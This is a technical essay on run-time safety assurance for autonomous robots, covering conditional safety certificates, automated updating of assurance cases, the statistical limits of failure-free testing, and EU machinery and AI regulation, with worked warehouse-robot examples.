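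Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a script changed the weather and the network calculated scores. The parts evidently work together, but the paper does not compare the scores with the detector's actual performance. A score of 0.9 should mean that the detector is right in about nine out of ten situations that receive it. Experts supplied the initial probabilities, so without such a comparison the scores are a systematic record of their opinions.

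One component of the score, the completeness of the training data, can also be high when the data cover few scenarios. The method calculates it by dividing the number of samples that show relevant scenarios by the total number of samples. A thousand pictures of one pedestrian in one rainy car park would get the highest possible value, although they cover a single scenario.

The method can also learn the limits of the domain from simulated drives, but the published rules show why a person needs to read the results. Two rules conflict for a car travelling at 60 km/h in rain of 1 centimetre an hour, under the same light and visibility. One places the car outside its domain because it is going faster than 43.79 km/h, and the other places it inside because it is going faster than 56.64 km/h and the rain is below 1.84 centimetres an hour. The first rule may have lost an upper speed limit in print,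 but then the car would be outside its domain at 50 km/h and back inside at 60. In heavier rain at 60 km/h, the rules place the car inside its domain if visibility is at most 2,615 metres and outside if visibility is better. Such patterns probably reflect chance features of the simulated data, and a logical check alone would not expose most of them.

### Guarantees that depend on conditions

A component can also offer a guarantee that holds only under certain conditions, instead of a score. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) describes such conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Each guarantee is a yes-or-no function of demands and run-time evidence. Demands are guarantees that the component needs from other components. Run-time evidence is anything the system can check for itself with a yes-or-no result, such as whether the temperature is within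 limits.

Safety experts or an authorised body examine the whole conditional statement in a ConSert before the product goes on sale. The machine later works out only which conditions are met. A ConSert fits run-time self-certification as Fisher and colleagues defined it, because people have already accepted the risk of each combination of conditions.

The example in the paper is a tractor that pulls a baler from another manufacturer. The baler controls the tractor's steering and speed, and stops it whenever a bale is ready to come out. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself during the stop. Near houses, where bystanders are more common, the protection against this has to meet a stricter level of the agricultural safety standard, ISO 25119, than in remote fields. The baler's certificate has three guarantees:

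- With the strictest protection, full automation is available.
- With weaker protection, it is available only in certain areas, which the machine could recognise from its satellite position and a map.
- A default guarantee always holds, but it permits neither automatic steering nor starting from a standstill.

No manufacturer could test every combination of tractor, baler and accessory in advance, so the machines compare their certificates when the farmer connects them. Schneider and colleagues present the example without an experiment. They also assume that the check of the tractor's location is itself safe, and showing this would take considerable work.

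The same idea can set a robot's speed. In an invented example, a delivery robot brakes at 1 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. It has to stop half a metre short of a person who keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The distance it needs at speed v is its own stopping distance, plus the distance the person walks in the meantime, plus the half metre:

0.2v + v²/2 + 1.6(0.2 + v) + 0.5

The certificate permits a speed only if the detector guarantees a range at least that long and a recent test has confirmed the brakes. For the highest speed, the function is

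permitted(1.5 m/s) = detectsPeople(5 m) ∧ brakesTested

| Range the detector guarantees | Brakes tested | Permitted speed | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Yes | 1.5 m/s | 4.65 m |
| 3.5 m | Yes | 1.0 m/s | 3.12 m |
| 2 m | Yes | 0.5 m/s | 1.85 m |
| None | Yes | 0 | – |
| Any | No | 0 | – |

The detector has its own conditional certificate, which guarantees a detection range of 5 metres with a clean lens and good light, 3.5 metres with a clean lens in dim light, and 2 metres with only its laser scanner. When half the lights in a corridor fail, the detector withdraws its 5-metre guarantee and the robot slows from 1.5 to 1 m/s. If dust then covers the lens, the robot slows to 0.5 m/s. If the detector sends no message at all, the demand counts as unmet and the robot stops. Treating a missing message as an unmet demand is also a closed-world assumption, but here it errs towards safety.

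The result is only as reliable as the check on the lens. Suppose dust has cut the real range to 2 metres, but the check still reports a clean lens, so the robot drives at 1.5 m/s. It needs 1.43 metres to stop, so it can avoid someone standing still. If the person is walking towards it, the robot is still moving at about 1 m/s when they collide.

Schneider and colleagues regard ConSerts as a first step towards Digital Dependability Identities. Such an identity is a machine-readable safety case for a single component, which the maker issues with the product and maintains throughout the product's life. *DEIS* (2021), which describes a project to develop the idea, proposes that software check these identities automatically when systems connect. The identities can contain much more than yes-or-no conditions; *Development Framework for Longitudinal Automated Driving Functions with Off-board Information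 Integration* (2019) allows for fault trees and Bayesian networks, among other models.

Identities from different makers are useful only if they share a vocabulary. If one company's "detects people within 5 metres" refers to standing adults, but a robot's demand includes a child crouching behind a trolley, the software will wrongly match the two. Schneider and colleagues therefore want each industry to standardise the safety properties that certificates refer to. A shared ontology could define these properties precisely, but someone would still have to test whether the detector recognises crouching children.

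### Regenerating the argument after a change

Conditional certificates cover changes that engineers foresaw. A software update or a new requirement may change the safety argument itself, and two research groups have automated part of the revision.

Abeywickrama and colleagues applied their continuous-assurance framework to a design for a nuclear inspection robot. The robot visits four points in a fixed order. It slows down if radiation passes one threshold, halts if it passes a higher one, and ends the mission if its battery runs low. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates quantities such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

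Whenever an engineer saves the file that lists the properties to check, a program reruns PRISM and writes a new GSN argument. The argument has one top goal, a strategy, and a subgoal for each property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand and add labels for a run-time phase that the group has not yet built. One such label is a confidence threshold of 0.95, below which a goal would reopen for review.

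The York approach covers more kinds of evidence. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, start with an argument in which some of the evidence is missing or out of date. An engineer rewrites each requirement in a fixed template. Software turns the requirement into a formal statement, and a suitable tool checks it against a model of the robot's software. The result replaces the old evidence in the argument, even if the check fails. Recording failures is important because an argument that kept its last successful result would hide the damage done by an update.

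| Robot | One of the requirements | Statements | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | The chance of running out of charge at any one office is below 0.5. | 3 | PRISM |
| Painting robot | The voltage setting goes to zero when the power supply is off. | 4 | FDR, a model checker |
| Underwater vehicle | The collision-avoidance software never gets stuck in a deadlock. | 1 | Isabelle, a theorem prover |
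| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | The software can reach the step in which it makes a new plan. | 4 | FDR |

Where other researchers had written the formal statements by hand, checking the generated ones gave the same results. The automated steps took less than 0.7 seconds in each case. Checking took longer, about 40 seconds for each office in the mail robot's model, which has some 644,000 states.

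People still do the slowest step, fitting each requirement into a template, which Yan and colleagues estimate takes 5 to 10 minutes. Using the template saves an estimated 3 to 10 minutes of writing a formal statement and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the argument, so an expert saves almost no time in the first round. The benefit comes from later rounds, when the software changes but the requirements do not, and from engineers who could not have written the formal statements themselves. Twelve statements about fairly small models show that the method works, but not how well it would work for an industrial safety case. As with the gatekeeper in Safe-ROS, the evidence applies to the robot only if the robot's code matches the model.

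### An up-to-date argument can still be a bad one

The mail robot's argument supports the claim that the robot will deliver the mail. One of its three requirements is that the robot has at most a 50% chance of running out of charge at each of eight offices. A robot with a 12% chance at each office would meet this requirement even if it ran out of charge on 96% of its missions. Another requires only that the robot avoids getting stuck in at least one possible sequence of events. The third sets a minimum for the average number of moves before the charge runs out. A robot could therefore meet all three and rarely deliver anything, while the software kept the argument up to date. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the completeness of a safety case also depends on having adequate claims and requirements, and they assume that an engineer reviews the result before it goes to an authority.

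A formula can also differ from the sentence it is meant to express. One property of the Manchester robot is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to its slower "caution" mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

F means "eventually", rad = 1 means that radiation is at the warning level, and sw = 1 means that the robot is in caution mode. The formula therefore requires that, with probability 1, a mission includes at least one moment when both are true. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored the next ten would pass. A perfectly safe robot on missions that never met any radiation would fail. A closer version would be

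P ≥ 1 [G (rad = 1 ⇒ F sw ≥ 1)]

where G means "always" and sw ≥ 1 covers both caution mode and the emergency mode in which the robot halts. Even this formula sets no deadline. PRISM can evaluate either one correctly, and the program can file either result under the same goal. Only someone who compares the formula with the sentence will find the mistake.

Regenerating an argument keeps its links and results current, but judging it requires deciding whether the claims are the right ones and whether the evidence bears on them. Software can help a little with that judgment. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* observes that most tools automate the structure and cannot fully assess whether an argument is coherent and correct. It proposes logical rules, including rules for exceptions and counter-evidence, to check more of the meaning. *Evaluating Assurance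 Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) adds that researchers have paid little attention to bias in automated evaluation or to explaining its verdicts. Assessors have to defend the decision to accept an argument, so an unexplained verdict would be of little use to them.

### How much failure-free hours can show

Test results have a limit of their own, which no notation removes. Suppose a robot has dangerous failures at a constant average rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The probability that it works for n hours without any is

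e^(−λn)

If the robot has worked for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is the failure rate at which the chance of n failure-free hours would be 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support a claim of at most about 3 failures per thousand hours.

The robot would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in aviation. That is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 running continuously. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The hours must also come from the same design in the same conditions, and hardly any robot keeps the same software for even one year.

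Real experiments are far smaller. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) tested a program that certifies what modular robots can do after they split or merge. The program made an unsafe commitment in about ten of 1,050 test episodes (0.95%), well below the 10% limit the researchers had set in advance. If the episodes are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1.6%. This is a good result for a research system, but supporting a claim of one unsafe commitment per billion episodes would take three billion episodes without any.

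Structural knowledge can make limited evidence more useful. One way is to record the conditions of each test hour in the same terms that define the operational design domain. In another invented example, a robot has run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

| Conditions | Hours without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, lights on | 2,700 | 0.001 |
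| Dry floor, lights off | 270 | 0.011 |
| Wet floor | 30 | 0.1 |
| All conditions together | 3,000 | 0.001 |

The bottom row is reassuring only if the robot will continue to spend 99% of its time on dry floors. On a wet floor, the evidence does not rule out a dangerous failure every ten hours. A query that groups test hours by condition reveals this, and the owner can then either pay for more wet-floor tests or keep the robot off wet floors, which removes the unsupported claim from the safety argument.

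A record of which parts depend on which can also keep old evidence usable after a part changes. If a mechanic replaces the battery, the hours of evidence for the person detector still count, unless the detector depends on the battery in a way nobody recorded.

Knowledge of a robot's structure cannot replace measurements of its parts. In the experiment with modular robots, simple rules based on a robot's shape could not detect a weak module, so they were safe only if they certified almost nothing.

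Structuring a safety argument appears to reduce testing most when an accident requires two failures. Suppose a robot can injure someone only if its person detector and contact bumper fail on the same occasion. If each has passed 30,000 tests without a failure, each fails at most about once in 10,000 occasions. If their failures are independent, both fail together at most about once in 100 million. Showing that directly would take 300 million tests, so the structure of the argument seems to make almost all of them unnecessary.

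As with the camera and the transponder that check each other's labels, the saving depends on the detector and the bumper failing independently, which the 60,000 separate tests do not measure. An ontology can disprove independence, for instance by showing that both devices draw power from the same cable. But an ontology that lists no shared cable does not prove there isn't one. Someone has to inspect the wiring, cut the power to one device and see whether the other still works.

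## What regulators and manufacturers would have to put in place

Inspecting the wiring between a person detector and a bumper costs money, so it helps if the law makes someone responsible for it. In the EU, that is usually the manufacturer. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It covers ground robots such as warehouse carriers and the valve robot. It excludes seagoing ships and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and largely leaves cars and aircraft to other laws.

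### When a maker may declare conformity alone

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, design it to meet many safety requirements and sign a declaration of conformity. For some products, the manufacturer also has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Anything not on the regulation's list of higher-risk categories | The manufacturer alone |
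| Part B of the list, which includes separately sold devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer alone if it follows harmonised standards or EU specifications that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body takes part |
| Part A of the list, which includes safety functions with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | A notified body always takes part |

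An ordinary warehouse carrier is not on the list. Unless its safety functions fall under Part A, its maker may assess it without a third party, even if it drives among people all day.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a machine built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), in April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first list under the new regulation. Without a suitable harmonised standard, the maker of a person detector needs a notified body even if the detector contains no machine learning.

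### Safety functions that learn

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Its recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A safety model that engineers write by hand should qualify if its rules stay fixed during operation, even though its fact base changes constantly.

The position is less clear for a neural network that stopped learning before the robot went on sale, such as one that recognises people in camera images. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, counts these "frozen" networks as self-evolving because their behaviour evolved during training. This is a loose use of the word, since a frozen network no longer changes, and Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading. But the EU's reasons for requiring outside assessment include opacity and dependence on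 data, which apply to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning.

Official guidance on this point is late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page by a seller of compliance software, reports that by 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters of its guide but had not finished those on AI-based safety functions and autonomous mobile machines. Notified bodies have begun to coordinate their own practice. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) include a sheet on self-evolving safety functions. Until the question is settled, a cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body.

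Even the broad reading leaves a gap for robots that use a semantic model. For a robot with built-in learning software, the mandatory outside assessment covers only that software. A notified body could therefore examine the network that recognises people without anyone outside the company reviewing the ontology that determines how far the robot stays from them.

### Changes after the sale

A change to a machine that is already on the market counts as a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

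- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes certain new protective measures necessary. These are either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine and has to reassess it and sign a new declaration. Private users who modify their own machines are exempt. The manufacturer can plan for later software updates by including them in the original risk assessment.

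| Event | Substantial modification? | Outside the approved limits? |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanic fits an identical battery | No | No |
| The maker installs an update that it assessed before the sale | No | No |
| The owner mounts a heavy arm, and the robot needs an extra scanner linked to its safety controls | Yes | Yes |
| The brakes wear until the stopping distance exceeds its limit | No | Yes |
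| The owner moves the robot from a dry hall to a wet walkway | No | Yes |

The regulation deals with worn brakes and wet floors mainly through the design requirements and the instructions for use and maintenance, so in practice somebody has to notice that the robot is operating outside its limits. A run-time check would be most useful in these cases.

Some risky software changes may also fall outside the definition of a substantial modification. Suppose an owner installs a route planner that steers the robot closer to people at corners, and the only remedy is a lower speed limit. The change increases the risk but requires neither a new guard nor a stronger frame, so it is not a substantial modification if the definition is read literally.

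### AI requirements arrive in 2028

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) stops the Act's requirements for high-risk AI from applying directly to machinery and has the Commission add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover areas including quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and reports of serious incidents. A robot that goes on sale in 2027 has to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems, but not yet the added requirements.

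Whether the new requirements apply to a piece of software will depend partly on what its provider says it is for. Under the amended AI Act, an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only for automation or efficiency does not count. In VIRF, the system that checks kitchen plans, the verifier clearly has a safety function. The language model that writes the plans probably does not, although it is the more likely source of danger. The whole robot still has to be safe, but the AI-specific requirements might apply only to the verifier.

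The 2026 regulation also lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" as a separate type of technology for which an assessment body can seek authorisation. This reflects the different skills needed to assess an ontology and a neural network. However, the list applies to bodies working under the AI Act, and the same regulation moved the assessment of machinery out of that system.

### Vehicles in the United States and the standard for industrial robots

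In the United States, manufacturers certify that their road vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can test them afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. The same system applies to automated vehicles. As of 2025, the standards covered equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well the driving software drove.

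A regulator can question a manufacturer's certification, as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did with Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. In 2022, Zoox certified its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The agency opened an investigation into that certification in 2023 and closed it in August 2025, when it granted the vehicle an exemption for demonstrations.

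The current international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the application and the work cell around it. The standard concerns robots with arms, while a driverless carrier without one falls under ISO 3691-4. *ARC*, the governance proposal, points out that ISO's robot standards evaluate physical matters such as collision forces, emergency stops and limits on movement, but not whether a robot recognises when it should refuse to act. A maker can use ISO 10218 to justify a stopping distance, but would need further evidence that the robot's reasoning selects the right distance for each object.

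### The legal status of a run-time check

A robot's own run-time check does not count as certification under EU machinery law or US vehicle law. In the EU, whoever signs the declaration takes responsibility for the machine, and a manufacturer must be a natural or legal person, which a robot is not. US law also requires the manufacturer to certify the vehicle. Run-time self-certification is compatible with these rules because people still approve the limits.

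The check can still help a machine to meet the law. Several of the EU's requirements come close to demanding one:

- A self-evolving machine that works with some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- An autonomous mobile machine must have a remote supervisory function where relevant. This function has to alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, and the machine must not be able to operate while it is inactive.
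- A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

The rule about the validation signal is the opposite of the default in Safe-ROS, whose gatekeeper let the nuclear inspection robot keep driving unless it received a stop signal. The rule applies only to remote-controlled machines. For autonomous robots, the regulation requires more generally that a fault in the control system not lead to a hazardous situation, so the maker has to work out what the robot should do when the safety software sends no signal.

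The EU also forbids robots and their operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the robot is learning. A robot that decided by itself to treat a wet floor as acceptable would break this rule, but one that only added a restriction would usually comply.

### What a sound run-time check would need

The law determines who is responsible for a robot, but it does not describe how to run a trustworthy check against a semantic model. The failures in the experiments suggest eight practical requirements.

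| Requirement | What can happen without it | What EU machinery law already demands |
|---|---|---|
| An approved safety model with a version number | Two robots apply different rules to the same person | The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely |
| A recorded source for every rule | An engineer deletes a rule whose purpose nobody remembers | Technical documentation, but no record for each rule |
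| Validated sensors | The robot applies correct rules to a worker it has mistaken for a machine | Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable |
| Tests with injected faults | A check that has stopped working looks the same as one that finds nothing wrong | Faults must not lead to hazardous situations |
| Tamper-evident logs | The maker or owner rewrites the record after an accident | Five years of data on safety-software versions and one year of safety decisions for self-evolving machines |
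| Limits on changes without fresh approval | The robot approves itself for new conditions | No self-made changes to settings or rules that could cause a hazard |
| An outside auditor | The maker's misconceptions go into both the rules and the tests | Only for products on the higher-risk list |
| A liable party | Each supplier blames another | The manufacturer, or whoever makes a substantial modification |

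A source for every rule matters because somebody has to translate safety documents into logic. In their 2020 framework, Fisher and colleagues wrote that written standards could not be turned directly into formal specifications that tools can check. They also found that most existing standards said little about autonomy or uncertainty. Each translated rule is therefore an interpretation. If the 2-metre distance for chemicals is linked to its source paragraph and the person who approved it, an auditor can judge the interpretation and an engineer can find the rules that a new edition of the standard affects.

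Fault-injection tests should concentrate on faults that leave the fact base consistent, because a reasoner finds contradictions easily. Testers could replace a worker's label with a rover's, leave a dirty lens marked as clean, delay the reasoner by a second or load last month's safety model. They could also shut down the safety program while the robot is moving. If the robot responds correctly to 300 randomly chosen faults of one kind, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such faults it would mishandle is about 1%. The maker should not choose the 300, since it would tend to choose faults it had already thought of.

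One way to make a log tamper-evident is to store with each entry a short code that a program calculates from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who edits an old entry then has to recalculate every code from that point on to hide the change. A maker with full control of the log could do that, so the robot should regularly send the latest code to somebody else, such as the auditor. If the code recalculated from the log differs from the auditor's copy, somebody has changed the log. This protects the record only after the robot has made it, so if the camera wrongly reported that the lens was clean, the log will preserve that error.

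A robot can be allowed to tighten its safety limits by itself, but it must get approval to loosen them. Suppose the assessors approved a braking value of 1 m/s² and a formula that calculates the speed limit from it. If the robot measures 0.8, it should use 0.8 at once and drive more slowly. If it measures 1.2, it should keep using 1 until somebody approves the higher value. A measurement that is too high then does not let the robot drive faster than the assessors allowed. The safety model should also set a minimum braking value, below which the robot stops and waits for a mechanic.

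### A heavier robot in the warehouse

Suppose a warehouse has twenty carriers that drive at up to 1.5 m/s, and the operator buys a heavier one from another maker. Both types take 0.2 seconds to react and can detect people 5 metres away. They have to stop half a metre short of somebody who keeps walking towards them at 1.6 m/s.

| | Existing carrier | Heavier carrier, fully loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 1 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
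| Detection range needed at 1.5 m/s | 4.65 m | 7.0 m |
| Highest permitted speed with a range of 5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.1 m/s |

If the operator copied the existing carrier's entry in the safety model, the new robot would drive at 1.5 m/s. It would still be moving at about 0.5 m/s when it reached the person. Every rule in the model would be correct, and so would the classification of the new machine as a carrier. To avoid this, the operator could proceed as follows:

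1. **Establish who is responsible.** The new carrier comes with its maker's declaration. Under EU law, however, several machines that people arrange and control as an integral whole can count as one machine. If the fleet and its central controller do, whoever put them together may be the manufacturer of the whole. The operator then has to work out whether the new carrier is a substantial modification of it.
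2. **Write a new version of the safety model.** An engineer adds the heavier type with its own braking value of 0.6 and a link to the test report, which states the load and the floor surface.
3. **Validate the sensors on the new robot.** A detector that sees people at 5 metres on a low carrier may do worse on a tall one, or when a wide load blocks part of its view.
4. **Test the fleet with injected faults.** The testers could give the robot a wrong weight for its load, or label the heavier carrier as an ordinary one.
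5. **Have the auditor approve the new version.** The auditor signs it digitally, and the robots refuse to load a version without a valid signature.
6. **Update every robot before the new one starts work.** The existing carriers also need to know how the heavier one brakes.
7. **Compare measured braking with the approved value.** The heavier carrier starts in a small area, and the log records how quickly it stops with real loads.

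Updating the whole fleet matters because carriers rely on each other to brake. Suppose an existing carrier at 1.5 m/s meets the heavier one head-on at 1.1 m/s. Their combined braking is 1.6 m/s², so they need 2.1 metres between them to stop without colliding, not counting reaction time or a safety margin. An existing carrier with the old entry would use a combined braking of 2 m/s², calculate that 1.7 metres was enough, and start braking about 40 centimetres too late.

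If wear reduced the heavier carrier's braking to 0.5 m/s² a year later, its permitted speed would drop to 0.95 m/s. The robot could slow down and keep working if the assessors had approved the formula for braking values that low. Otherwise it would have to stop, even though its calculation was correct.

### Three proposals from 2026

In 2026, several groups proposed ways to manage such changes. The three proposals below cover how to grant permission to work at a site, replace a robot's capabilities and reconfigure a service.

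| Proposal | What it governs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *ARC* | Whether one robot may do one kind of task at one site | Design only |
| Qin and colleagues | Whether a new version of a capability may replace the old one | Simulation |
| Osmani | Whether a reconfigured robot service is still admissible | Proofs and case studies on paper |

*ARC* combines three layers. A safety benchmark tests the AI model, an independent body certifies the complete robot, and the site operator authorises that robot for a particular kind of task at that site. A robot authorised to move parcels in one warehouse would need separate authorisation to move chemicals there or to work in a second warehouse. The scheme also limits autonomy according to how the robot learns, so a robot that keeps learning on site has a lower limit than one whose software is fixed. If a robot stops meeting its conditions, the system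 automatically suspends its authorisation and lowers its autonomy level.

Automatic suspension suits run-time self-certification because it only takes permission away. The scheme also improves on simply stopping the robot by requiring it, after a failure, to secure anything it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait.

The thresholds for earning permission are weaker than they look. In one example, a robot that works near people in an institution needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400. Even if the robot had no interventions in that time, the 95% upper bound on its true rate would be 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit, assuming interventions occur at a constant average rate. It would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention to support the limit. *ARC* describes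 the thresholds as proposals that nobody has validated, and the company behind it, Wybe Labs, also wrote two of its three layers.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested their method, though only in a simulator. In their design, a robot's capabilities are software modules, and each new version has to pass four checks:

- **Interface:** The robot's planner can still call the module.
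- **Policy:** The existing safety rules still constrain it sufficiently.
- **Behaviour:** It does not act in new and undesirable ways.
- **Recovery:** The robot can still abort the action safely or return to the old version.

A new version first runs in an isolated test environment. It then runs in "shadow" mode alongside the working version, without controlling the robot. If it passes, the system activates it, monitors it and switches back to the old version if its behaviour drifts.

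The experiment had six rounds of upgrades and 15 random variations of each. When the robot installed every upgrade without checks, it completed 72.9% of its tasks, but 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. With the checks, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. Shadow mode was also useful, because 40% of the regressions (ways an upgrade made things worse) did not show up in the isolated tests.

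These results are good evidence that an upgrade needs more than a test in isolation, but weaker evidence that the checks would catch an unfamiliar problem, because the harmful upgrades included the four kinds of fault that the checks look for: changed interfaces, expanded permissions, unsafe behaviour and damaged recovery functions. If each of the 90 rounds is an independent trial, a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. When behaviour drifted after activation, returning to the old version worked in only 79.8% of cases, so the robot needs another safe response when that fails.

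If such a system activates upgrades on its own, its legal status depends on what the maker planned. The maker could include a defined range of upgrades and the four checks in the original risk assessment. An upgrade outside that range would need fresh approval, even if it passed every check. For the heavier warehouse robot, the range might include a new version of the route planner but not a new braking value.

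Osmani's mathematical framework adds conditions for acceptable change to a service-robot ontology, because consistency alone is not enough. He proves that a reconfigured service remains admissible if it satisfies four conditions, which he calls closure, stability, capacity control and evaluative invariance. The last means, roughly, that the standards for judging the service stay the same. The framework also covers changes that are acceptable separately but not together, as with the warehouse robots' distance rules.

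The proofs show what would follow if a robot met the conditions, but not that any particular robot meets them. Showing that requires measurements, which are likely to be the expensive part. One of Osmani's ideas would be useful even without the rest of the theory. A robot could keep a record of configurations that assessors have certified and those that have failed, and reuse only the certified ones. A warehouse could start such a record with an ordinary database.

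### Independence and liability

Continuous checks are most useful for catching gradual changes. If a robot's brakes are equally likely to cross their limit on any day of the year, a yearly inspection finds the problem six months late on average. A robot that measures its deceleration every time it stops could find it the same day. It could also detect a dirty lens or a wet floor, which may be gone by the time an inspector arrives.

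However, a maker that writes both the rules and the software that checks them has a conflict of interest. Unnecessary stops annoy customers. In the OntoCBF warehouse, treating every load as hazardous prevented a third of the deliveries of ordinary loads, so a maker has a commercial reason to prefer a laxer default. It could also treat a missing sensor reading as normal, and the log would then show a robot that never left its limits. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who wrongly believes worn brakes lose at most a tenth of their strength will put that belief into both the safety model and the test.

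The EU makes manufacturers responsible for conformity assessment because, it says, they know their own products best. It also notes that about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and outside assessments are harder for them to afford. These are good arguments against auditing every robot and every software update, but much weaker ones against having an outsider read the safety model, which may contain only about a hundred rules, and choose the faults for the tests.

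A reasonable division of work would let the maker write the rules and build the checker, while an auditor approves each version of the safety model and sets the fault tests. The auditor should also hold the key that signs approved versions, so that the maker cannot install a laxer one without approval. Some conflict of interest would remain, because makers pay for their assessments and an auditor who fails too many products may lose customers. Publishing the share of injected faults that each auditor's approved robots missed would make lenient auditors easier to spot.

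The Machinery Regulation determines who must ensure that a machine complies, but liability law determines who must compensate a person injured by the robot. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. If the heavier carrier hit someone, its maker might be liable if it had stated the wrong braking value. The company that set up the fleet might be liable if it had copied the old carrier's value, and the detector's supplier might be liable if the device had not achieved its stated range. A version history and a complete log would help a court tell these cases apart.

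The legally required logs may not be kept long enough for that. For self-evolving machines, the regulation requires the record of safety decisions to remain available for only one year, and only so that the maker can show an authority that the machine conforms. An injured worker may make a claim after that year has passed. The purchase contract for the heavier robot should therefore specify how long the operator and the maker keep the full log, and who may read it after an accident.
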